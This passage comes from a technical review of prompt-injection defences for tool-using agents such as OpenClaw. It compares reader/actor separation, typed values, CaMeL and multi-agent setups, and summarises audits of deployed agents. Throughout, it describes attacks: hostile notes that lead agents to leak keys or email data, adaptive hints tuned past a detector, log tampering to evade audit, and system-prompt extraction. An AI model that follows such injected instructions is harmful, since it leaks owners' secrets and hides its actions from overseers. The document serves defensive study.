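| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

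The formula overestimates every time, probably because successes cluster in certain scenarios. When Opus 5 operated a computer's screen, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one scenario, so the rate there was about 7.5%. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a similar spread for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven of 21 scenarios and less than 20% in nine. Even when the average success rate is low, an agent that resembles one of the weak scenarios can be at high risk.

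However, an attacker who sees the agent's replies can use them to improve the next message, so p may be higher for later attempts.

A rate limit slows the attacker. If the agent reads at most ten outside messages a day, 500 messages take 50 days to get through, and the chance that an attack succeeds in the first week is about 30%. The limit also delays legitimate messages, and a per-sender limit does little against an attacker with many addresses.

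Detection can change the result more. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the owner, who then blocks the attacker for good. The probability that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p = 0.5% and d = 5%, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%, however many messages they are willing to send. If only 1% of failures alert the owner, the chance rises to 33%. Both estimates assume the attacker cannot return under another name.

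An attacker can also send one message to each of 500 owners, so that no single owner sees repeated attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, the expected number of hijacked agents is 2.5, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Many of those agents would run the same model, so the attacker might hijack none or a great many.

### The case for a resistant agent

An undivided agent can still do open-ended jobs that are difficult for a separated one, such as fixing whatever the chat's members are complaining about. Making an agent resist prompt injection does not have to reduce its utility, the share of legitimate tasks it completes. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after PIPETTE's training, compared with 61.86% before.

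An OpenClaw owner can also switch from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 by changing one setting, without redesigning the agent. In Anthropic's coding test, that switch cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. Few owners will write a broker policy, so a defence built into the model probably protects many more people.

OpenClaw's maintainers note that more capable models in a family resisted attacks better in the competition, but Anthropic's browsing test gave a different order. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time on Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Claude Sonnet 5. An owner can't assume that the newest or most capable model is the safest for a particular job.

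The strongest argument for resistance to injection is that it prevents harm from actions a broker has to permit. A model that ignores a hostile note prevents both an unwanted restart and a false summary, neither of which the group's broker could detect. This is also a good reason to use a resistant model as the reader in a separated design.

### Damage after a successful attack

An attack success rate is the chance that an attacker reaches one chosen goal. It doesn't measure what else the agent could have done while following the attacker's instructions. Two agents can have the same 0.5% rate even if one can only add calendar entries and the other can read a server's private key.

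Better training makes a hijacking less likely but does not reduce the worst damage a successful one can do.

Test environments are also designed to limit harm. Zhao and colleagues used test accounts and a wallet with a small balance, so a successful theft cost them little. Their success rates measure whether each attack achieved its goal, not what an agent might do weeks later if the attack left a standing rule in its memory files.

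## Experiments that separate the reader from the actor

The broker on the volunteer group's server can only do jobs that fit its list of requests. For more open-ended work, a designer can give the dangerous tools to an actor, but the reader then has to pass the actor some information about the untrusted text. Researchers have tested passing written summaries, short hints, typed values, and references to values that the actor never sees.

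### Two agents in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, split an OpenClaw agent in two and attacked it with hostile emails from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message while it summarised an inbox. Participants made 461,640 submissions against two older models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini. Cheng and Tsao kept 41,173 that had succeeded in the challenge's first phase, and removing duplicates left 22,899.

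Cheng and Tsao first sent all of these attacks to a single OpenClaw agent running gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defences. The attacks succeeded 649 times, or 2.83%. They credit better training for the low rate, but nobody had written these attacks for gpt-5-mini, so an attacker who practised on it would probably do better.

They then ran the 649 successful attacks against three other configurations.

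- **Structured output alone.** One agent still reads the emails and can send email. It writes its summary in JSON, a text format with named fields, here for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.
- **Two agents.** The reader's only tool stores a summary. The actor can fetch the summary, send email and store a result, but it never sees the original emails. The summary is ordinary text.
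- **Both.** The reader has to write its summary in the JSON format.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded. In the last two scenarios, the agent also searched a store of documents and added what it found to its context.

| Scenario | Attacks | Structured output alone | Two agents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 emails | 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| 10 emails | 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
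| 10 emails and document search | 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with budget figures as the target | 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

OpenClaw had not given the reader a tool for sending email, so it could not send one whatever the hostile text contained. The two-agent version without JSON resembles the summarising agent that OpenClaw's maintainers recommend, so its 0.31% result is some evidence that their advice works.

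### Chance, selection and leaked text

Cheng and Tsao count the attack success rate against the undivided agent as 100% because they kept only the 649 texts, out of 22,899, that had succeeded against it. They did not run that agent again. Language models vary from run to run, so some of the 649 attacks may have worked by luck. If all 22,899 texts had the same 2.83% chance of success, a second run of the 649 against the same agent would give only about 18 successes.

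The structured-output run suggests a rough minimum for the effect of the split. In that run, one agent still read the emails and held the email tool, and 92 attacks succeeded. Unless the JSON format made the agent easier to fool, the plain agent would have failed at least about that often on a second run. With two agents, only two attacks succeeded, so the split reduced successful attacks by a factor of roughly 46 or more. Cheng and Tsao's figure of 323 is the most favourable estimate, but a factor of 46 is still large.

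The evidence for structured output is much weaker. Its apparent sevenfold improvement could be partly or entirely luck. In the divided agent, successes fell from two to none when structured output was added, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zero successes in 649 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.46% for similar attacks, at 95% confidence.

Cheng and Tsao call the defence structural because the actor never receives the raw email. But injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries (about 413) in the full design. A program checked each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, but it only recorded what it found, so the actor received every summary.

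The actor did not act on any of this content. Cheng and Tsao think the summaries removed the persuasive framing that made the attacks work. This is plausible, but it describes how gpt-5-mini reacted and doesn't limit what the actor could have done. The body summary field accepts any text, so a hijacked reader can still pass the actor instructions to use any of its tools.

An attacker who knew about the split would try to write text that the reader would repeat and the actor would follow. The challenge's participants had no reason to do this, and Cheng and Tsao did not test it.

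They also did not measure utility. The user wanted only summaries, so the actor never had a legitimate reason to send an email, and an actor that never used the tool would have scored perfectly. An actor with a shell is harder to protect, because its owner regularly needs it to run commands. The experiment supports taking the shell away from the agent that reads the volunteer group's chat, but it does not show how an actor with a shell would respond to a summary that mentions the server's private key.

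### Short hints to an actor with a shell

Twin Agent comes closest to testing shell access, because its actor runs bash commands. Hu and colleagues call the reader the Explore Agent and the actor the Safe Agent. At each step, the Explore Agent reads the untrusted text along with the Safe Agent's history. It picks the command it would run next, which is never executed, and decides whether the Safe Agent needs another fact to make the same choice. If so, it sends a hint. A detector screens the hint, and the Safe Agent then chooses the command to run. The Safe Agent's instructions describe hints as untrusted background information.

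The main test used 232 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software projects. The agent has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. Hu and colleagues added instructions to the bug reports for the agent to write a secret code to a file or delete a file. All the agents in this test used GPT-5.2, and hints were limited to 100 characters.

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Attack success |
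|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strictly separated, with no messages to the actor | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

The strictly separated agent failed every task because its actor never received a description of the bug. The short hints restored all of the lost utility.

The undivided agent's 97.0% is high for a fairly recent model, probably because the user has told the agent to act on the bug report, so an extra request in the report looks like part of the job. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini. A fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list, but 43.3% of the time when the user's request specified everything. An owner who tells a chat agent to fix whatever the members are complaining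 about is making the riskier kind of request.

Hu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo with a 200-character limit. Attack success fell from 41.5% to 0.1%, while utility rose from 61.9% to 62.9%, a difference of one task in 97. Utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7% in tasks that used the chat service Slack, but travel and banking tasks improved enough to offset this. Each group had only 16 to 40 tasks, so some of these changes are probably due to chance, but the Slack result matters for a chat agent.

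They also tested 60 tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent, which simulates business software. They chose the customer-records and finance tasks because injections worked best there. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, successful attacks fell from 16 to 2 and utility fell from 96.7% to 93.3%. With GPT-5.2, successful attacks fell from 6 to 2, a drop that chance could explain, and utility stayed at 95.0%.

Twin Agent, which runs two agents, cost about twice as much as the undivided agent on the bug-fixing tasks when hints were limited to 50 or 100 characters.

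### An attack adapted to the hints

Hu and colleagues also built an attack tailored to this design. An attacking model rewrote a hostile hint for up to 100 rounds, guided by the detector's instructions and the Safe Agent's replies. Ten runs for each of the two goals produced 20 hints. The researchers then put text in the bug reports to make the Explore Agent copy one of these hints word for word, and it did so every time.

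In single-step tests, none of the hints made the Safe Agent carry out the attack. Over whole tasks, however, 11 of 232 attacks (4.7%) succeeded. Testing one step at a time therefore missed failures that developed over a longer run.

The detector blocked every hostile hint in 175 of the tasks. At least one hint got through in the other 57, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those, or about 19%. Much of the protection in this test therefore came from the detector, and adaptive attackers have bypassed detectors in agents that don't separate reading from acting.

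Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful attacks five times each, and none of the 55 runs succeeded. They conclude that the original successes were random. The results are more consistent with attacks having a small chance of success on many tasks than with attacks always succeeding on a few. The reruns also show how much chance could have affected Cheng and Tsao's 649 attacks, which had each worked once. Repeated attempts still make a success more likely. At a 4.7% chance each, 20 independent bug reports would give the attacker about a 62% chance of at least one success.

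The tests only partly support Hu and colleagues' assumption that short injections rarely work on strong models. When they varied the limit on hint length between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints increased both utility and attack success, but 100 characters were enough for the 11 successes. In one of them, the hint presented the attacker's change as the fix for the bug. A false claim about a bug can be short and need not look like an instruction, so neither a length limit nor a detector works well against it.

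The limit also applies to each hint separately, and the Explore Agent can send one at every step, so a hijacked Explore Agent could send 3,000 characters over 30 steps. An attacker could therefore spread gradual persuasion over several hints. The researchers did not build such an attack because of the cost.

### Command output in the shared history

In the bug-fixing test, both agents read a history that contains the output of every command, and the Safe Agent also reads the project's files directly. The hint is therefore the Safe Agent's only source of untrusted text if neither the files nor the command output contains text from outsiders.

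Hu and colleagues treat the project's files as trusted and put attacks only in the bug reports. That trust is reasonable for a small project whose owner wrote all the code. But many projects include contributions and libraries from strangers, and a comment in one of those files would reach the Safe Agent without a length limit or a detector.

The problem is worse for a chat agent. If the Safe Agent on the volunteer group's server printed the web server's log or a saved copy of the chat, it would read text written by outsiders, such as the note about the private key. The designer would have to send such output only to the Explore Agent, which would report back in hints. In the AgentDojo and DecodingTrust-Agent tests, Hu and colleagues treated all tool output as untrusted and kept it from the Safe Agent, but the agents in those tests did not have a shell.

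### Numbers and fixed choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader send the actor only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, choices from a fixed list, and short lists of these. The reader can also store free text under a name, and the actor can pass that text on without reading it, as in the dual-LLM pattern.

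The reader cannot send an instruction in words, even if an attacker controls it completely. This guarantee holds for any model, provided the designer limits the size of the values. A very long integer, or a long enough list of choices, could encode a sentence. That sentence could do harm only if the actor decoded it, but Jacob and colleagues still limit the length of lists to rule this out.

The first of their three agents shops online, where a hostile product review can contain an instruction not to buy something. The reader gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The actor receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. A hostile review can then have little more influence than an ordinary negative review, although someone who posts enough fake reviews can still move the median.

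The second agent arranges meetings by email. The reader converts the other person's emails into a list of time slots, which the actor compares with the user's private calendar. A separate model writes the reply without seeing the emails. Attacks leaked calendar details in 63.0% of cases when the agent was undivided and in none when it was divided. Dividing the agent did not reduce utility for either the shopping agent or the meeting agent.

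The third agent fixes bugs and has a shell. It works in four steps:

1. The reader studies the bug report and a copy of the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories, an estimate of the size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place has a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug".
2. A planner receives these values and a clean copy of the code, and writes three plans for a repair.
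3. A judge that has seen the bug report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The actor receives the reader's values and the chosen plan. It makes the repair in another clean copy of the code.

This is much narrower than a Twin Agent hint. In a project with about 4,000 files of 1,000 lines each, specifying one place in the code takes about 35 bits, while specifying 100 characters takes about 657.

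The reader in this design also runs shell commands, so a hostile bug report can still lead directly to a command. If the sandbox is well configured and contains no secrets, the damage stays in the reader's copy of the code, because only the actor's changes go into the final repair. The experiment ran in isolated containers and counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's file appeared in the final repair.

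Jacob and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Attack success fell from 98.9% to 0%, but the number of bugs fixed also fell, from 123 (68.3%) to 81 (45.0%). The researchers attribute this loss to details in the bug reports that the typed values could not express. Twin Agent lost no utility with the same model on a largely overlapping set of tasks, but it has no comparable guarantee.

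False information can still cross the boundary. A hostile bug report could make the reader label a working password check as faulty logic, and the actor might then weaken the check. Jacob and colleagues don't count this as prompt injection and did not test it. Their attacks used one fixed text for each agent, so the zeros mainly confirm that the boundary worked as designed.

Each new job also needs its own set of values. For the bug-fixing agent, Jacob and colleagues reserved 52 tasks for development and needed considerable testing to find values that worked. An owner with one recurring job might accept that effort, but it is a lot for a general assistant.

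### CaMeL's fixed program

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does not let the planning model read any value from outside. The planning model, the actor in this design, writes a short Python program from the user's request. This is the program-writing version of the plan-first pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. For the volunteer group, the program might look roughly like this.

```
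messages = read_chat()
summary  = ask_reader("Summarise these messages", messages)
restart_service("web")
post_to_group(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. The reader produces the summary, but the planning model never sees it. The interpreter records that the summary came from the chat, and it can check a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy could stop the program from emailing private data to anyone not allowed to read it. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm an action, which brings back the problem of careless approvals.

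*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee as control-flow integrity. Because the program is planned in advance, the note about the private key cannot add a step, but the program may have branches. If it restarts the service only when a member reports a fault, an attacker can trigger a restart with a false report.

Control-flow integrity also doesn't protect the values in a permitted call. Someone has to write a policy to stop an attacker from replacing Bob's email address, as in DeepMind's example. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies because any particular choice would have been arbitrary. Their experiments therefore test only the fixed program.

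Garby and colleagues, cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues, found that the interpreter can treat a value as trusted even when it depends on an untrusted condition. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value now reveals that the email lacks the word. Garby and colleagues also found that when CaMeL retries a failed program, the pattern of failures can leak information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow.

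Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models against adaptive attacks, in which a model rewrote each attack six times with only the number of successes as feedback. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. By contrast, the rewriting raised attack success against PIGuard, a detector, from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini.

### The utility cost of CaMeL

The same comparison found that CaMeL lost more utility than any other defence on four of the five models. In the AgentDojo test by Hu and colleagues, CaMeL cut utility from 61.9% to 30.9%. They allowed it 3 attempts at each program instead of the usual 10 to save computation, but the original CaMeL paper also reported low utility, at about 35%.

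Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models seem to write programs that anticipate more of what can happen, so the reduction may keep shrinking.

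Most of the failures occurred because the program was finalized before the agent had read anything. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the job needed a step the program did not have. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

The planning model also has to know the structure of each tool's output before it sees any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description. That takes little work for a calendar, but shell commands produce output in many forms, and error messages are especially hard to predict. CaMeL therefore suits an agent with a dozen well-documented tools much better than one with a general shell.

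Tracking where values come from may reduce utility less when the system does not fix a program in advance. Ma and colleagues tested ROPE, which allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. On AgentDojo, utility fell by at most 7 percentage points. On a more open-ended set of tasks, it fell from 46.7% to 43.3% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adaptive attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on both models. Several of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

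### Boundaries between several agents

Dividing each agent correctly is not enough if the agents send one another free text. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack, but the database contained a hostile instruction to email the data to an outside address.

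The database agent and the coordinator handled the text safely because neither planning model read it. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its planning model read the hostile instruction and added the email to its program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it occurred even though every agent had its own protection. Free-text delegation between OpenClaw agents has the same weakness. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a plain-language message and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the message. The interpreter enforces the separation by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's output.

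They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, the task completion rate was a further 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with separate CaMeL agents.

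The attacks were fixed texts, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. For the strongest models, such tests can measure the drawbacks of separation but hardly its benefit.

### The results side by side

Each arrow in the table points from the undivided agent's result to the divided agent's. The models and tasks differ between rows, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

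| Experiment | What crosses the boundary | Tools at stake | Attack success | Utility | Adaptive attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Tsao, two agents | Free-text summary | Sending email | 100% (by selection) → 0.31% | Not measured | No |
| Cheng and Tsao, two agents with JSON | Summary in named fields, some of them free text | Sending email | 100% (by selection) → 0% | Not measured | No |
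| Twin Agent, SWE-bench Lite | Hints of up to 100 characters; the actor also reads files and command output | Shell | 97.0% → 0%; 4.7% with adaptive attacks | 61.2% → 62.5% | Both kinds |
| Twin Agent, AgentDojo | Hints of up to 200 characters | Email, files, chat, travel and banking | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% | No |
| Twin Agent, DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Hints of up to 100 characters | Customer records and finance | 10.0% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 95.0% | No |
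| Twin Agent, DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hints of up to 100 characters | Customer records and finance | 26.7% → 3.3% | 96.7% → 93.3% | No |
| Jacob and colleagues, shopping | Two scores for each review | Buying products | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% | No |
| Jacob and colleagues, meetings | List of time slots, and text the actor cannot read | Email and calendar | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% | No |
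| Jacob and colleagues, bug fixing | Categories, file numbers, line numbers and the number of a plan | Shell | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% | No |
| CaMeL, tested by Hu and colleagues | References to values | Email, files, chat, travel and banking | 41.5% → 0% | 61.9% → 30.9% | No |
| CaMeL, tested by Ma and colleagues | References to values | Chat, travel and banking | Most effective of ten defences overall | Largest loss on four of five models | Yes |
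| Multi-CaMeL | Plain messages free of tool output, and references to values | Email, files, chat, travel and banking | 12.9% → 0% | 24.8 points lower on AssetOpsBench | No |

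## Audits and attack tests of deployed agents

Most experiments on separation used agents that researchers had built or rebuilt for the purpose. Owners install finished products with chat adapters, skills, a web server and default settings, and an attacker can use any of these. Researchers have therefore attacked running copies of these products, read their source code, and examined their published security flaws.

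### Sixteen attacks on four agents

In a May 2026 study, Pirch and colleagues sorted OpenClaw-type agents into four groups and tested the agent with the most GitHub stars in each group.

- OpenClaw, version 2026.4.15, represented the full-featured agents. It ran with its default settings.
- IronClaw represented the agents that put security first. It runs many of its tools inside WebAssembly, a restricted environment for programs, and lets them reach only listed web addresses.
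- Nanobot represented the minimal agents, with a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines. Its sandbox is off by default, but the researchers turned it on because the project recommends it.
- NemoClaw represented the wrappers. NVIDIA's developers built it to run an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container, with a network filter and settings the agent cannot change.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers could reset to a saved state before every trial. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, checked for the event the attacker wanted, such as a write to a protected file. This is more reliable than reading the agent's reply, because an agent can claim to have done something it didn't do, or take an action and then undo it. The monitor also tracked processes and containers that the agent started. The researchers counted a trial as a failure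 if the event did not occur within a time limit.

In 11 of the 16 scenarios, the attacker is someone whose messages the agent accepts. In one of these, the attacker simply asks in the chat for a secret stored in a file in the owner's home directory, which resembles the volunteer group's problem with the private key. Pirch and colleagues class the other five as attacks through skills. One of the five is the clearest case of indirect prompt injection in the set, because the agent has to read a file that contains an instruction to run a command.

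The table counts the successful attacks. Where an agent lacked the feature under attack, it also gives the number of scenarios that applied.

| Aim of the attack | Scenarios | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected commands or downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reach the data of another user or skill, or the agent's memory | 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 5 |
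| Reach the agent's code, prompt or settings, or secrets on the host | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Message other people or fetch any web address | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tamper with logs or evade the security audit | 2 | 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 |
| All | 16 | 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 |

### Failures that a sandbox can and cannot stop

The three agents with sandboxes blocked 13 of the 15 attempts to reach the agent's own code and settings or secrets on the host. The other two succeeded because of small mistakes, which let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt. All three agents blocked the request for the secret in the home directory. OpenClaw, without a sandbox, blocked none of the attempts.

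When the attacker wanted something that belonged to another user or skill, 11 of the 13 applicable attempts against the same three agents succeeded. On all four agents, one user could get the agent to reveal another user's secret. A sandbox can keep an agent out of the owner's home directory, but the agent needs its memory and transcripts to work, so these stay inside the sandbox with it. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation between contexts in any of the agents, so the same model can read several people's conversations.

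OpenClaw's maintainers would not count most of the attacks between users as flaws, because their trust model gives everyone who can message an agent the same authority over it. That answers the complaint about OpenClaw's promises, but an owner who connects the agent to a group chat is still exposed to these attacks.

On OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, an attacker could make the agent delete entries from its own session logs because the agent had permission to write to them. A broker that keeps its log under a separate account would prevent this.

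All four agents also sent messages to people outside the conversation when an attacker asked them to. A filter on outgoing messages could stop this, and so could a reader that can only reply to the chat it is reading.

Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs, and labelling every piece of text with its origin. They think this is feasible but did not build it.

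### Three trials and one main model

Each attack had up to three trials and counted as successful if any of them worked. An attack that works one time in five would therefore count as successful about 49% of the time. This fairly tests whether an attack is possible, since a real attacker can also try again, but the totals are not per-trial success rates.

Failures are uncertain too, since an attack that fails three times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greatest when the attack failed because the model refused. If it failed because a sandbox hid the file, repeating the same attack would probably fail as well.

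The main tests used one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Pirch and colleagues argue that their attacks target weaknesses in the agents, regardless of the model. They repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models, and the OpenClaw results only partly support that claim.

| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw, of 16 | Successful attacks on IronClaw, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
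| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 resisted all five attacks on the host's files and secrets, even without a sandbox. The instruction hidden in a file worked on OpenClaw only when it ran Qwen. The headline figure of 16 out of 16 therefore overstates the risk to an OpenClaw owner who uses a strong model.

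However, Pirch and colleagues did not reword the attacks that failed on OpenClaw, to save money. On IronClaw, a simple rewording overcame a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 returned another user's secret only in redacted form, but it had already read the secret. IronClaw's sandbox stopped four attacks regardless of which model was used.

### Separate accounts in a larger test

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with ordinary computer systems to find protections that the agents lack. They built SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 attack tasks, around five such protections, including least privilege and the separation of data from instructions. They ran it on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw (a variant of OpenClaw with extra defences), using five models on each.

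Every task ran in a fresh container. The researchers planted fake credentials with unique markings in the agent's workspace. A program, rather than a language model, judged the results. It searched nine output channels for the credentials, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and the gateway's log. For attacks on memory, it checked whether a planted instruction survived a restart and influenced the next conversation. For indirect injection, it checked whether the agent had followed a document's instructions instead of the user's.

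The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over the five models.

| Type of task | Tasks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills and plugins | 100 | 68.0% | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| Tampering with memory or settings | 60 | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Credentials crossing a boundary | 146 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 100 | 53.6% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
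| All | 406 | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

The overall rate varied by agent and model, from 20.2% for NemoClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 to 69.7% for both OpenClaw and NemoClaw with GPT-5.4. These rates cover more than prompt injection. They include some credential tasks with no attacker in the conversation, as when a user asks to see a project's configuration and the agent displays a password. The indirect injection tasks are closer to the volunteer group's situation. On OpenClaw, those attacks succeeded 17% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 67% with Gemini 3 Flash.

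NemoClaw's result is the most relevant to separation because it runs the gateway and the program that executes tools under different accounts. Its average was only 1.8 percentage points lower than OpenClaw's. The tool program still carries out what the model requests, and the model reads everything in one context. OpenClaw's node host has the same weakness with default settings.

In the four-agent test, by contrast, NemoClaw's container stopped four of the five attacks on the host and the agent's files. The location of the secrets probably explains much of the difference, because a container protects what the owner leaves outside it. Niu and colleagues put the credentials in the workspace, where the agent had permission to read them, while Pirch and colleagues put theirs in places like the owner's home directory.

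### Gains from removing features

SeClaw's average was 18.6 points lower than OpenClaw's, partly because it lacks features that some of the attacks need. Twenty tasks used a malicious plugin, a program that comes with a skill and runs inside the gateway's process. These attacks succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with all five models, because they didn't need to deceive the model, but never on SeClaw, which does not load such plugins. Another six attacks relied on settings that SeClaw doesn't have. Leaving out these 26 tasks would narrow the gap to roughly 13 to 15 points.

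The group's broker gets its security in the same way, by having no operation for copying files. Users give up some functionality in both cases. For example, SeClaw's users cannot extend the agent with plugins from skills.

SeClaw's other defences helped some models far more than others. The overall rate fell from 69.7% to 21.9% with GPT-5.4, but only from 21.9% to 20.9% with Opus 4.6. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of indirect injections that succeeded rose from 58% to 71%.

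Niu and colleagues attribute the worse results partly to SeClaw's structured tool calls. When OpenClaw sent a notification as ordinary prose, the model could leave out a password. SeClaw's notification tool has a required field for the message body, and some models filled it with the real password. Typed requests can therefore leak secrets if they include a free-text field. The requests to the group's broker contain only an operation and the name of a service, so they have no room for a secret.

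### OpenClaw's published flaws

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw in a program and usually names the version that fixes it. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. An earlier version of their analysis covered 190.

| Part of OpenClaw | February 2026, 190 advisories | April 2026, 470 advisories |
|---|---|---|
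| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Channel input | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Execution policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Agent context | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Other | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |

Many of the flaws in channel input involve the same mistake. In 13 advisories from the earlier set, an adapter checked the list of approved senders against a display name or username, which people can change, instead of the permanent account number. Someone who took an approved person's name could give the agent orders. The mistake kept recurring because OpenClaw had 15 chat adapters, each with its own code for checking senders.

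Sandboxing did well in the four-agent test, but the sandbox advisories show a weakness in OpenClaw's version. Before a fix in February, OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker, which runs the containers, without checking whether they were safe, so a bad setting could give the agent access to the host.

### Why the shares do not measure risk

Only 2.3% of the advisories concern the agent's context, mostly because OpenClaw's maintainers do not accept prompt injection alone as a vulnerability and so publish no advisory for it. The low share does not mean that injection is a minor problem there.

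The few advisories about context each concern a particular route into it. In one, the description of a Slack channel reached the system prompt. In another, a message from one agent session arrived in a second session as if the user had typed it. The developers fixed the second flaw by recording whether each message came from an outside user, another session or OpenClaw itself, and by adding a short label for the model. Suwansathit and colleagues propose keeping such records for everything in the context, so that ordinary code could check where an instruction came from before allowing a tool call. That would help with the note about the private key if the code could identify which text had led to the call.

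Each flaw also gets one advisory, regardless of how many attackers exploit it. Installing the update removes the flaw, but the model may still follow instructions in an email. The counts depend on where researchers look, too. A coordinated audit supplied the first 73 advisories, and by April the execution policy had fallen from first place to third even though 31 more advisories about it had appeared. To estimate risk, an owner would need to know how often attackers try each route, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

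### A search of the source code

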